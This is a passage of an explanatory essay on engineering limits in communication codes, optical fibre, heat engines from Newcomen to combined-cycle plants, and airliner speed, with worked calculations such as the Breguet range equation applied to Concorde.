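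Sahai and Grover (2008) showed in *The price of certainty* that this trade-off applies to every code, at least in an idealised model of the decoder. The model is a chip of small processors, each connected to a few neighbours and using a fixed amount of energy in each round of messages. With four connections per processor, the estimate of a bit can draw on at most 5 received symbols after one round, 17 after two and 53 after three. The number of symbols the estimate needs grows as the inverse square of the gap between the code's rate and the channel's capacity.

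Halving the gap therefore requires four times as many symbols, which takes about 1.3 more rounds. Each further halving uses roughly the same extra energy but saves only half as much signal power as the one before. Eventually the extra energy exceeds the saving, so the system with the lowest total power transmits with more power than the Shannon limit requires. This is an economic optimum in the sense used for the light bulb, with energy in place of money.

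How close to capacity a link should operate depends on its length. Grover, Woyach and Sahai (2010) report in *Towards a communication-theoretic understanding of system-level power consumption* that decoders on links shorter than 10 metres often use as much power as transmitters, or much more. Some of these links use no code. Circuit simulations by Ganesan and colleagues show that more complex codes become worthwhile as the distance grows or the permitted error rate falls. In a crowded band, raising transmitter power to save decoding power causes interference for neighbouring links. Grover and colleagues found that better codes then allow more links to share an area.

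Energy also affects the choice between code families. In *Long Polar vs. LDPC Codes under Complexity-Constrained Decoding* (2025), Krieg, Rübenacke and colleagues compared polar codes with the LDPC codes used in satellite and space standards. For a code of rate 1/2 with 16,384 data bits, the LDPC decoder needed 334 operations per data bit to match the error rate that the polar decoder reached with 18. Across all twelve cases, it needed roughly 10 to 19 times as many operations as the polar decoder. LDPC codes performed better when the decoder could run for many rounds. These counts are a rough guide to energy because they leave out memory and wiring. Ganesan and colleagues proved that as decoders grow, the wires eventually consume more energy than the processors.

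### The nonlinear limit in optical fibre

A radio link can carry more data if its transmitter uses more power. In an optical fibre this works only up to a point, because intense light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass. The light in each wavelength channel then distorts its own signal and the signals in neighbouring channels. The distortion is tiny over each metre but builds up over hundreds of kilometres.

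A standard approximation treats the distortion as extra noise that grows with the cube of the signal power P:

SNR = P / (N + ηP³)

N is the noise from the amplifiers along the route, and η depends on the fibre, its length and the spacing of the channels. The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the distortion, ηP³, equals half the amplifier noise. Doubling the power from that point multiplies the distortion by eight and lowers the ratio by 40%. Halving N raises the best ratio by a factor of only about 1.6, because the power that gives the best ratio also falls.

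Mitra and Stark described such a peak in 2001, in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fibre communications*. Engineers often call it the nonlinear Shannon limit, but it is closer to a paradigm limit than a physical bound, because it applies to receivers that treat the distortion as noise. Nobody knows the true capacity of a nonlinear fibre. The distortion follows known equations, so a receiver could in principle calculate it and undo part of it. In practice, a receiver usually receives only its own channel, not the neighbouring channels that disturb it, and the calculation uses a lot of power.

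Probabilistic shaping brings links closer to the maximum data rate by sending strong pulses less often than weak ones. Fast links send pulses with several possible levels, and the simplest method uses all levels equally often. Shannon's formula assumes a bell-curve distribution, in which strong pulses are rare. Using all levels equally can require up to 1.53 dB more signal power for the same data rate.

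A pulse that uses the four levels −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often carries 2 bits at an average energy of 5 units. If the transmitter uses the two inner levels 70% of the time, the average energy falls by 32%, to 3.4 units, but the data falls by only 6%, to 1.88 bits. By Shannon's formula, a 6% cut in data should reduce the power needed by only about 16%. The transmitter can use the difference to space the levels further apart. It can also adjust the data rate in small steps by changing the probabilities, without changing the error-correcting code. Commercial optical equipment began to use this technique, called shaping, around 2018.

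### Growth by adding channels

Once codes and shaping had recovered most of the lost decibels, extra power could add little capacity, because capacity grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing the power among more channels works far better. A channel with a ratio of 1,000 carries about 10 bits per second per hertz. Splitting the same power equally among ten channels, each with the first channel's bandwidth and noise, gives each a ratio of 100 and a capacity of about 6.7, for a total of 67.

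In mobile radio, most of these channels came from reusing the same frequencies in different places. Martin Cooper, who led the team behind the first handheld mobile phone, estimated that the number of conversations the radio spectrum could carry grew a millionfold in about 45 years. He attributed a factor of 25 to using more spectrum, 5 to dividing it more finely, 5 to better modulation and 1,600 to smaller cells. These are round numbers, and Cooper had founded a company that sold antennas for reusing spectrum, but smaller cells would still be the largest factor even if his estimates were far off. Transmitters and receivers with several antennas add more channels within the same cell, because signals that take different paths reach each antenna in a different mixture, and the receiver can separate them.

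Engineers increased the capacity of optical fibre first by adding wavelengths and then by adding parallel paths inside the fibre. Most long-distance systems use a band 4 to 5 terahertz wide. In 2024 an international team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) sent 402 terabits per second through a standard fibre by using 37.6 terahertz. That is 10.7 bits per second per hertz over two polarisations, so the record came from using about eight times the usual bandwidth rather than from an unusually efficient signal. NICT's other records used fibres with several cores, some of which carry light in more than one pattern, or mode.

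| Experiment | Distance | Parallel paths | Total, terabits per second | Per path, terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fibre, 2024 | 50 km | 1 | 402 | 402 |
| 38 cores with 3 modes each, 2023 | 13 km | 114 | 22,900 | 201 |
| 19 cores, 2025 | 1,808 km | 19 | 1,020 | 54 |

The fibre of 2025 was no thicker than a standard one, at 0.125 millimetres, so existing cabling methods could suit it.

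Adding channels costs more than improving a code. Once designed, a better code can serve millions of receivers, whereas each new channel needs its own transmitter and receiver, much as a larger computing cluster needs more chips. Adding channels can keep increasing total capacity, but it lowers the cost per bit only if the equipment gets cheaper or the channels share parts such as amplifiers and cable.

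### Hollow-core fibre

Glass also absorbs and scatters light. Even very pure silica has small variations in density that freeze in place as the fibre cools and scatter some light. The best solid fibres lose about 0.14 dB per kilometre, and decades of refinement have brought only small improvements. In Markov's classification, this is a material limit.

Hollow-core fibre avoids most of the scattering because the light travels through air or another gas. Thin glass tubes around the hollow centre reflect the light back into it, so very little of it touches glass. In 2025 Petrovich and colleagues, from the University of Southampton and Microsoft, reported a loss of 0.091 dB per kilometre in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*. After 100 kilometres, 12% of the light would remain, compared with 4% in the best solid fibre. The loss stayed below 0.2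 dB per kilometre across a band 66 terahertz wide, which leaves room for many more wavelengths.

Light also travels almost 50% faster in air than in glass, which shortens the delay. In late 2024 Microsoft announced plans to install 15,000 kilometres of hollow-core fibre for its data centres within two years. The fibre is harder to make and join than solid glass, and its advantage depends on whether factories can match the low signal loss achieved in the laboratory over long distances.

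The change of medium also raises the nonlinear limit. Air distorts light roughly a thousand times less than glass, and η depends on the square of this property, so it falls by a factor of about a million. In the model above, the best signal power and the best signal-to-noise ratio both rise a hundredfold. Capacity grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so this adds only 6.6 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation. The amplifiers would have to supply a hundred times as much power to achieve this gain, and noise in the transmitters and receivers would probably limit the link first.

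## Heat engines and the Carnot limit

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Most power stations, ships, trucks and cars run on one. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the hot and cold temperatures limit the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. Raising the hot temperature raises the limit but also puts more strain on the metal that holds the hot gas or steam, so a better engine usually needs new materials, unlike a better code.

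### Why some heat has to go to waste

The limit follows from the observation that heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Physicists express this by saying that the total entropy of everything involved never falls. A body's entropy rises by Q/T when it takes in heat Q at absolute temperature T, and falls by Q/T when it gives that heat up. An engine might, for example, take heat from a furnace at temperature Th and release some of it to a river at temperature Tc.

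1. The engine takes heat Qh from the furnace, whose entropy falls by Qh/Th.
2. It releases heat Qc into the river, whose entropy rises by Qc/Tc.
3. The engine returns to its starting state after each cycle, so its own entropy doesn't change. The river must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the furnace loses, which means that Qc is at least Qh × Tc/Th.
4. Energy is conserved, so the work is Qh − Qc. As a share of Qh, it is at most

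1 − Tc/Th

With a furnace at 600 kelvin and a river at 300, at least 500 of every 1,000 joules end up in the river.

An engine that exceeded this limit could make heat flow from cold to hot with no outside work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Suppose an engine turned 60% of its heat into work between the same two temperatures. From 1,000 joules it would deliver 600 as work and release 400 into the river. The work could drive an ideal 50% engine backwards as a heat pump, which would take 600 joules from the river and deliver 1,200 to the furnace. Together, the two machines would move 200 joules from the river to the furnace.

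The hotter an engine already runs, the less a further rise in temperature increases its Carnot limit. A typical steam plant uses steam at about 540 °C, or 813 kelvin. With surroundings at 288 kelvin (15 °C), its Carnot limit is 64.6%, and steam 100 degrees hotter would raise the limit by 3.9 percentage points. At 1,873 kelvin, the approximate gas temperature in the newest large gas turbines, another 100 degrees adds only 0.8 points. Designers can do little to lower the temperature on the cold side, because an engine can't release heat to anything colder than its surroundings.

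### From mine pumps to combined-cycle plants

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. The engine turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into work. James Watt patented a separate condenser in 1769, which let the cylinder stay hot, and his engines reached roughly 3%. The Carnot limit for steam at atmospheric pressure, which has a temperature of 373 kelvin, is 23%, about eight times the efficiency of Watt's engines.

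Watt and his business partner charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal their engines saved. Copper and tin mines in Cornwall, which had to bring in coal by sea, accepted these terms. Many collieries kept their Newcomen engines for decades because they could fuel them with coal too poor to sell.

Later engineers raised the steam's pressure and temperature and replaced pistons with turbines, in which steam expands through rows of blades on a spinning shaft. Thomas Edison's 1882 power station, which still used pistons, turned 2.5% of the fuel's energy into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. By the 1960s the best American steam plants reached about 40%, and the average was about 33%.

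The most efficient power stations today use two engines in succession, an arrangement called a combined cycle. The first is a gas turbine, which compresses air, heats it with a gas flame, and uses the hot gas to spin its blades. The exhaust leaves at more than 600 °C, hot enough to raise steam for a second turbine. If the gas turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine converts 37% of the remainder, the steam turbine adds 21% of the original energy and the plant reaches an efficiency of 64%.

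The verified efficiency record for a combined-cycle power plant is 64.18%, set by Siemens Energy in May 2024 at the Keadby 2 station in England, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. In 2012 the record was 60.75%, at Irsching in Germany, according to *Lausward power plant to break three world records* (2012). GE (2018) announced 63.08% for a plant in Nagoya, Japan. The record has risen by about 3.4 percentage points in twelve years, faster than GE's rule of thumb, stated when it opened a French plant, that a 1% gain normally takes ten years of development.

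Ordinary commercial plants are nearly as efficient. The trade magazine POWER reports that an 852-megawatt plant that opened in Turkey in May 2026 should exceed 63% efficiency, after subtracting the electricity the plant itself uses.

### How far the record is from the limit

With gas at 1,873 kelvin and surroundings at 288, the Carnot limit is 85%, which is 1.32 times the Keadby plant's efficiency. This comparison is slightly unfair, because Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature. In a gas turbine, the compressor heats the air to about 700 kelvin before any fuel burns. The flame then heats it to 1,873, so much of the heat enters well below the peak temperature.

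Carnot's rule applies to each small portion of this heat at the temperature where it enters. Adding up the portions gives the same limit as if all the heat had entered at a single mean temperature:

(T2 − T1) / ln(T2/T1)

Here T1 is the temperature at which heating starts and T2 the temperature at which it ends. For 700 and 1,873 kelvin, the mean is about 1,190 kelvin and the bound falls to 76%. The gap to this bound is only 1.18.

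The 76% figure depends on a design choice. A stronger compressor would deliver hotter air and raise the mean temperature, but it would also use more of the turbine's work. Designers can also burn some of the fuel partway through the expansion, which adds heat at a higher mean temperature. The 76% therefore applies to one kind of engine cycle, unlike the 85% limit, which holds for any engine working between those two temperatures.

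Burning turns a fuel's chemical energy into heat, and the Carnot limit applies only to heat, so neither figure is a limit on the fuel itself. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas without burning it, and thermodynamics would let an ideal one convert nearly all of the fuel's energy.

| Reference | Bound | Gap at 64.18% |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical energy of the gas | about 100% | 1.56 |
| Carnot limit at the peak temperature, 1,873 K | 85% | 1.32 |
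| Carnot limit at the mean temperature, 1,190 K | 76% | 1.18 |

The 64% record is somewhat uncertain. Modern Power Systems reports that the figure comes from tests at the site, which engineers corrected to standard air conditions and external companies evaluated. Guinness World Records does not state whether the figure includes the electricity the plant uses itself, or how the testers counted the energy in the gas. The industry usually leaves out the heat held in the water vapour from burning, as energy statistics do for boilers. Including that heat would lower 64% to about 58%.

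### Efficiency at maximum power

An engine that reached the Carnot limit would produce no power. Heat flows into the engine's working fluid only if the fluid is cooler than the source, and the flow slows as their temperatures get closer. An engine with its fluid as hot as the source would waste none of the available work, but it would take infinitely long to finish a cycle.

Curzon and Ahlborn, in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975), asked how efficient an engine is when it produces as much power as possible. A simple version of their model has an ideal engine whose heat has to pass through a wall. The heat flow is proportional to the difference between the source temperature Th and the fluid temperature Tw, and the engine turns a share 1 − Tc/Tw of that heat into work. The power is therefore proportional to

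(Th − Tw) × (1 − Tc/Tw)

A hot fluid makes the first factor small, and a cool fluid makes the second factor small. The product is greatest when Tw equals √(Th × Tc), and the efficiency is then

1 − √(Tc/Th)

For a source at 1,873 kelvin and surroundings at 288, the best fluid temperature is 734 kelvin and the efficiency is 61%.

| Fluid temperature | Efficiency | Power, as a share of the maximum |
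|---|---|---|
| 500 K | 42% | 84% |
| 734 K | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 K | 71% | 90% |
| 1,400 K | 79% | 54% |
| 1,873 K | 85% | 0 |

The Keadby plant exceeds 61% efficiency without breaking any physical law, because the formula describes the engine that gets the most power out of a given heat exchanger. An owner who pays for fuel will want to trade some of that power for efficiency. In the model, giving up 10% of the power raises the efficiency from 61% to 71%, and a heat exchanger about 11% larger recovers the lost power. Gas turbines also don't fit the model on the hot side, because the fuel burns inside the working fluid and its heat doesn't have to cross a wall.

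Curzon and Ahlborn reported that their formula describes existing engines well, but one of the three power stations in their comparison, a Canadian nuclear plant, ran at 30% efficiency where the formula gives 28%. In *Engine efficiency at maximum power, entropy production and equilibrium thermodynamics* (2014), Bhattacharyya found that a simpler approximation gives better bounds for working engines. He also derived the Curzon-Ahlborn expression from classical thermodynamics, without considering how fast heat flows. A close match between the formula and a real plant is therefore weak evidence that the plant runs at maximum power. *H. B. Reitlinger and the origins of the Efficiency at Maximum Power* (2014) traces the formula to an earlier publication, from 1929.

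### What the metal can withstand

Hot metal under load stretches slowly, a process called creep, and a stretched turbine blade eventually breaks or rubs against its casing. The loads are large because the blades spin fast. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) mentions forces of up to 33 tons on a 7-pound steam turbine blade, more than 9,000 times its weight.

The gas in a modern gas turbine is hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades, which is somewhat above 1,600 kelvin. The blades survive because air from the compressor flows through their hollow interiors and out of small holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. A ceramic coating also slows the heat. Manufacturers grow some blades as single crystals, because creep, the slow deformation of metal under load, is fastest along the boundaries between crystals. Much of this technology came from aircraft engines.

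Cooling the turbine blades reduces the benefit of hotter gas. The cooling air takes work to compress, bypasses the flame and chills the hot gas when it rejoins the flow. Hotter gas needs more of this air unless the alloys or coatings improve. Very hot flames also produce nitrogen oxides, which pollution laws restrict.

Steam plants cannot use the same method. A boiler's flame heats the outside of a tube while steam flows inside it, so the tube wall has to be hotter than the steam. The high-pressure steam also pushes outwards on the tube and corrodes it. Steam plants therefore run at 540 to 620 °C, while gas turbines run at about 1,600 °C. In a combined cycle, the gas turbine uses heat at temperatures that steel tubes couldn't survive, and the steam turbine uses the remaining heat.

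### The plateau in American steam plants

Efficiency in American steam plants rose for about eighty years and then stopped. Gordon, an economist, collected data on nearly all American fossil-fuelled plants from 1948 to 1987. His figures give the heat, in thousands of British thermal units, that new plants needed to generate each kilowatt-hour in their first full year of operation. One kilowatt-hour equals 3.412 thousand British thermal units, so dividing 3.412 by a plant's figure gives its efficiency.

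| First full year | Heat per kilowatt-hour | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–52 | 12.3 | 28% |
| 1953–57 | 10.3 | 33% |
| 1958–62 | 10.0 | 34% |
| 1963–67 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 1968–72 | 10.0 | 34% |
| 1973–77 | 10.4 | 33% |
| 1978–82 | 10.6 | 32% |
| 1983–86 | 10.6 | 32% |

The historian Richard Hirsh called this plateau technological stasis. In Hirsh and Sovacool's account, some plants reached 40% but broke down so often that managers stopped ordering them and bought less efficient, more dependable ones. Gordon, who draws on Hirsh's earlier book, gives about 48% as the theoretical limit for these plants, well below the Carnot limit for their steam. Getting past 40% required exotic steels, and each further gain cost much more than the last. Typical plants of the 1960s used steam 100 °F (56 °C) hotter than those of the 1950s, which made corrosion fifty times faster. Parts that had not cracked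 before began to crack.

Before the Second World War, manufacturers made each design a little hotter or larger than the last and fixed its faults before going further. After the war, demand for electricity grew so fast that they planned the next step before they had experience with the current one. One result was the supercritical boiler, in which the pressure is so high that water turns into steam without boiling. Supercritical units made up 63% of new installations in 1970–74 but only 6% in 1981–82.

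Supercritical pressure reduced fuel use by about 2%, a saving that even a short breakdown could cancel. If replacement electricity costs a utility twice as much as the fuel the plant would have burned, one extra week of downtime per year costs as much as the more efficient boiler saves.

The Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, which opened in 1960, ran at a higher temperature and pressure than any earlier plant. It worked, but its engineers learned that a slightly lower temperature and pressure would make more economic sense. According to Invention & Technology, engineers have built supercritical plants that way since.

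Size made the problems worse. From 1969 to 1980, American 100-megawatt units were available 83% of the time and 900-megawatt units only 63%, according to figures Gordon takes from the economists Joskow and Rose. Their data suggest that supercritical pressure reduced availability less than increasing unit size from 500 to 900 megawatts did. Hot, high-pressure plants may therefore have had a bad reputation partly because they were large.

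Environmental rules do not explain the start of the plateau. Gordon points out that the trouble began with equipment made in the early 1960s, while utilities began responding to the rules only after the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The rules probably contributed to the later decline, because exhaust scrubbers use some of the plant's output.

Cheap fuel doesn't fully explain the plateau either. If it had been the main reason, the 1973 oil crisis should have revived demand for efficient plants, yet supercritical orders collapsed in the following years. This evidence is imperfect because interest rates also rose and electricity demand slowed, giving utilities less reason to buy any large, expensive plant. But it suggests that reliability mattered more than the price of coal.

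Coal plants that opened later in Denmark, Germany and China rose above the plateau and passed 45% efficiency, with better steels and, in Denmark, cold seawater for cooling. Manufacturers also learned from their failures. Gordon reports that breakdowns of Westinghouse equipment after its first year fell from 9% for units shipped in 1965–69 to 0.5% for those shipped in 1980–84. The American plateau therefore resembles an economic optimum just below a paradigm limit. Corrosion and cracking made hotter steam expensive, but the cost fell as materials and experience improved.

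### Engines with different duties

Engines in use today range in efficiency from about 20% to 64%. Large, slow ship diesels reach about 50%, and the best slightly more. Their cylinders are so big that little of the gas touches the walls, which reduces heat loss. Truck diesels averaged about 46% in 2020, according to Bosch (2020).

Truck diesels are still improving, at least on test stands. DieselNet's *Weichai launches a 53% BTE heavy-duty diesel engine* (2024) reports that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified an engine from the Chinese manufacturer Weichai at 53.09% brake thermal efficiency. The company had reached 50.23% in 2020 and 52.28% in late 2022, according to Diesel Progress' *Weichai unveils diesel engine with 53.09% thermal efficiency* (2024), so it gained nearly three percentage points in less than four years.

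Car engines are less efficient, partly because of the way petrol burns. In an idealised petrol engine, the efficiency is

1 − 1/r^0.4

where r is the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston squeezes the gas. A ratio of 10 gives 60%, and a ratio of 15.5 gives 67%. Real engines get much less, because they lose heat through the cylinder walls and out of the exhaust. If the compression is too strong, the mixture of petrol and air ignites too early, which engineers call knock. A diesel engine compresses only air and injects the fuel at the end, so it can use a higher ratio.

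*Development of 43% Brake Thermal Efficiency Gasoline Engine for BYD DM-i* (2021) describes a car engine that reached 43% efficiency with a compression ratio of 15.5. Its designers limited knock partly by feeding cooled exhaust gas back into the cylinders. In 2024 the Chinese carmaker BYD announced a successor with 46% efficiency, about the same as the average diesel truck engine in 2020.

Those are peak figures that engines seldom approach in ordinary driving. A car needs a powerful engine for accelerating and climbing, but uses only a small part of that power most of the time. Friction hardly falls when the driver needs less power. Suppose an engine turns 45% of its fuel's energy into work on the pistons and always loses 6 kilowatts to friction and pumping air. It is 41% efficient at an output of 60 kilowatts, 22% at 6 kilowatts, and 0% when idling. Conventional petrol cars typically average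 20 to 30% on the road. Hybrids do better because an electric motor and battery let the engine run near its most efficient point or switch off.

Hours of use and fuel prices explain part of the difference between these engines. The table below shows roughly what one extra percentage point of efficiency is worth per year for each kilowatt of engine power. The assumed figures are all round numbers. Gas costs $20 per megawatt-hour of heat, ship fuel $500 per tonne, diesel $1.20 per litre, petrol $1.50 per litre, and nuclear fuel $6 per megawatt-hour of electricity. The ship runs at half power, the truck covers 120,000 kilometres a year with a 350-kilowatt engine, and the car covers 12,000 kilometres a year with a 100-kilowatt engine.

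| Engine | Efficiency | Hours per year | Fuel per kilowatt per year | Saving from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gas plant | 64% | 6,000 | $190 | $2.90 |
| Large ship diesel | 50% | 6,000 | $270 | $5.20 |
| Truck diesel | 46% | 1,700 | $120 | $2.60 |
| Car in ordinary driving | 25% | 300 | $11 | $0.40 |
| Nuclear plant | 33% | 8,000 | $48 | $1.40 |

An economic explanation fits the car well. One more percentage point of efficiency saves a car owner about $42 a year, so an improvement that adds $500 to the price takes twelve years to pay for itself. A truck owner saves over $900 a year and would recover the $500 in about seven months. A cost model in which each further gain costs more than the last has the same general pattern.

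The ship fits less well, because it has the strongest incentive in the table but is less efficient than the gas plant. Ships commonly burn heavy oil, whose impurities would corrode the hot blades of a gas turbine, and a combined cycle needs bulky boilers that would take up cargo space. A gas plant burns clean fuel, stays in one place and can spread the cost of complicated equipment over hundreds of megawatts.

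Nuclear plants are inefficient mainly because their steam is cool. Cheap fuel, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. Most reactors heat water under pressure, and steam reaches the turbine at about 285 °C (558 K). The Carnot limit at that temperature is 48%, and a plant that is 33% efficient falls short of it by a factor of about 1.5. The average American steam plant of the 1960s had the same efficiency with hotter steam, so it fell short of its own limit by a factor of about two.

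Raising a nuclear plant's efficiency from 33 to 34% would also give 3% more electricity from the same reactor. At $50 per megawatt-hour, this is worth about $12 per kilowatt each year, nearly nine times the saving on fuel. This gives owners a good reason to want hotter steam, but water and the metal that encloses the fuel make it hard to get. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide to carry the heat instead, and reach about 41%. Like the American steam plants, they worked but were difficult and expensive to build. Several took many years longer to build than planned, and Britain's next nuclear plant used pressurised water.

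The claim that engines stalled far short of their limits fits cars and nuclear plants better than the best gas plants. A car that averaged 45% efficiency instead of 25% would use 44% less fuel. A water-cooled reactor could produce about a quarter more electricity if it matched the efficiency of the British gas-cooled design. A gas plant that improved from the current record to the 76% bound would save only 15% of its fuel, and the record is still rising.

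## Speed of airliners, ships and trains

Jet airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the late 1950s. Modern engines and airframes work best at around Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound. Most airliners have cruised near that speed for four decades, according to the aviation consultancy Landrum & Brown (2025).

| Aircraft | First airline service | Cruise Mach number | Speed, km/h |
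|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 0.82 | 870 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 0.84 | 890 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2.04 | 2,170 |
| Airbus A320 | 1988 | 0.78 | 830 |
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | 0.84 | 890 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 0.85 | 900 |
| Airbus A350 | 2015 | 0.85 | 900 |

The speeds are approximate and apply above 11 kilometres, where sound travels at about 1,060 km/h. The 525 knots (972 km/h) often quoted for the 707 was a fast cruising speed at a lower altitude, where the air is warmer and sound travels faster.

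Physical limits do not explain this plateau. The American SR-71 spy plane cruised above Mach 3 from the 1960s to the 1990s, and in 1967 the X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h. Orbital speed is roughly thirty times the speed of an airliner and thirteen times that of Concorde.

Concorde did come close to a paradigm limit. At Mach 2.04, the air stopped by its nose heated to about 124 °C, and its aluminium alloy airframe would have weakened if it had become much hotter. Boeing's planned 2707, a rival funded by the US government, was to fly at Mach 2.7. The air at its nose would have reached about 260 °C, so Boeing chose titanium for the airframe.

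### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

An aircraft sends out pressure waves, which travel at the speed of sound. Below that speed, the waves move ahead of the aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before it arrives. Above that speed, the aircraft outruns the waves, and the air pressure jumps abruptly in a shock wave. The shock turns some of the aircraft's energy into heat, and this loss acts as extra drag.

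An airliner's drag starts to rise sharply before it reaches Mach 1, because air speeds up as it flows over the curved top of the wing. At Mach 0.85 some of this air is supersonic, and it slows down again through a shock wave. At higher speeds the shock wave strengthens and can make the flow break away from the wing. Between about Mach 0.85 and Mach 1.05, the drag coefficient of an ordinary airliner shape can more than double.

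Designers delay this rise by sweeping the wings back, because only the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge produces the shock. With 35 degrees of sweep, a wing at Mach 0.85 behaves roughly like a straight one at Mach 0.70. A rule of thumb called the Korn equation estimates the Mach number at which drag starts to climb steeply:

M = κ/cos Λ − t/cos² Λ − c/(10 cos³ Λ)

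Here Λ is the sweep angle, t is the wing's thickness divided by its front-to-back width, and c is the lift coefficient. κ describes the quality of the wing's cross-section, and is about 0.87 for older shapes and 0.95 for the flatter-topped ones used since the 1970s. For a wing with 35 degrees of sweep, a thickness of 11% and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the older shape gives Mach 0.81 and the newer one Mach 0.90.

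Designers could have used this improvement to make airliners faster, or stayed at Mach 0.85 and made the wing about a third thicker, which makes it lighter for its strength and leaves more room for fuel. They mostly chose thicker or less swept wings. Landrum & Brown describe the same priorities in aircraft research generally, which has aimed for larger, quieter and more economical aircraft with longer range. Chipmakers made a similar shift when they added processor cores after clock speeds stopped rising.

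Above Mach 1, the drag from shock waves depends strongly on shape. For the ideal slender body, this drag is proportional to the square of the volume and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the length, so doubling the length at the same volume cuts it to a sixteenth. Concorde was therefore 62 metres long, with a cabin only wide enough for four seats in each row.

### The Breguet range equation

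The Breguet equation, named after a French aircraft builder, shows how drag affects the fuel an aircraft needs. In level flight lift equals weight, so drag equals the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. The engines have to supply energy equal to drag times distance. As the aircraft burns fuel it gets lighter and needs less for each further kilometre, which gives the equation its logarithm:

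R = (h/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

R is the range. The other terms are:

- h/g is the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by the strength of gravity. For kerosene it is about 4,380 kilometres, the height to which the fuel could lift its own weight if gravity did not weaken with height.
- η is the engine efficiency, meaning the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft forward.
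- L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. At a ratio of 19, each tonne of aircraft needs a push equal to the weight of 53 kilograms.
- W₁/W₂ is the weight at the start of the flight divided by the weight at the end. It rises with the share of the take-off weight that is fuel.

Speed doesn't appear in the equation, but it affects engine efficiency and the lift-to-drag ratio. The table compares Concorde with a Boeing 787-9, using typical published values.

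| Quantity | Concorde | Boeing 787-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-to-drag ratio in cruise | 7.2 | 19 |
| Engine efficiency in cruise | 41% | 39% |
| Maximum take-off weight | 185 tonnes | 254 tonnes |
| Full fuel load, as a share of that weight | 52% | 40% |
| Largest payload, as a share of that weight | 7% | 21% |

Concorde's engines were as efficient as those of an airliner that entered service almost forty years later. A jet engine pushes an aircraft by throwing air backwards, and it wastes least energy when the exhaust moves only a little faster than the aircraft. Subsonic engines need large fans for this, but at Mach 2 a fast, narrow exhaust works well. Concorde's intakes also compressed the air about sevenfold before it reached the engines. Concorde was less efficient in cruise than subsonic airliners almost entirely because of its lower lift-to-drag ratio.

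The German aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann, who contributed to Concorde's wing, proposed a rough rule for the best lift-to-drag ratio at Mach number M:

4(M + 3)/M

The rule gives a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 18 at Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2.04, levelling off towards 4 at very high speeds. Faster flight therefore uses more fuel, but the rule includes no speed at which flight becomes impossible.

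A supersonic airliner burns almost all of its fuel overcoming drag and very little gaining speed. The kinetic energy of one kilogram at Mach 2.04 equals the energy in about 4 grams of kerosene. Without air resistance, an aircraft could cross an ocean on little more than that per kilogram of aircraft, but it needs air for lift. Engineers can still reduce drag with a better shape.

### One Atlantic crossing

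For the trip of about 5,600 kilometres from London to New York, the Breguet equation with the values in the table gives a fuel burn of 35% of take-off weight for Concorde and 16% for the 787. At its maximum take-off weight, Concorde would burn about 65 tonnes, or 650 kilograms for each of its 100 seats. The aviation site Avi-Go gives about 83,000 litres for the trip, or roughly 66 tonnes. The agreement is partly luck, because the equation leaves out taxiing and the climb.

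A 787-9 with 290 passengers and no cargo would take off at about 198 tonnes and burn 31 tonnes of fuel, or nearly 110 kilograms per seat. Concorde therefore needed about six times as much fuel per seat. It burned 2.2 times as much for each tonne of take-off weight, and it weighed 2.7 times as much per seat at take-off because of its slender cabin and the weight of the extra fuel.

*Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Concorde made the crossing in about 3.5 hours, compared with about 7 for an airliner today. Concorde cruised 2.4 times as fast but only halved the time, because it had to taxi, climb and approach the airport at ordinary speeds. At an assumed fuel price of $800 per tonne, the extra 540 kilograms of fuel cost about $430, or $123 for each hour saved. If fuel is the only extra cost, a passenger who values an hour at more than $123 gains from the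 faster flight.

Few passengers value their time at as much as $123 an hour, which is equivalent to an income of nearly $250,000 a year for someone who works 2,000 hours. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation advised its analysts to value an hour of air travel at about $63 for business trips and $36 for personal ones. The aircraft also costs more per seat. If the ticket costs $1,500 extra in each direction, the break-even value rises to about $430 an hour.

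Supersonic flight compares better with business class. A business-class seat takes up the space of about three economy seats, so its share of the 787's fuel is about 330 kilograms. The extra fuel for supersonic flight then costs about $73 per hour saved, which is close to the official value of an hour of business travellers' time. But business-class passengers can work or sleep during the flight, so saving an hour may be worth less to them.

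Airport time also reduces the benefit. If a traveller spends four hours getting to and from the airports, queuing and boarding, Concorde would cut the whole journey from 11 hours to 7.5, saving 32% instead of 50%. Halving the flight time again would save only another 1.75 hours, and even an instantaneous flight would leave a four-hour journey.

### Why airliners stayed below Mach 1

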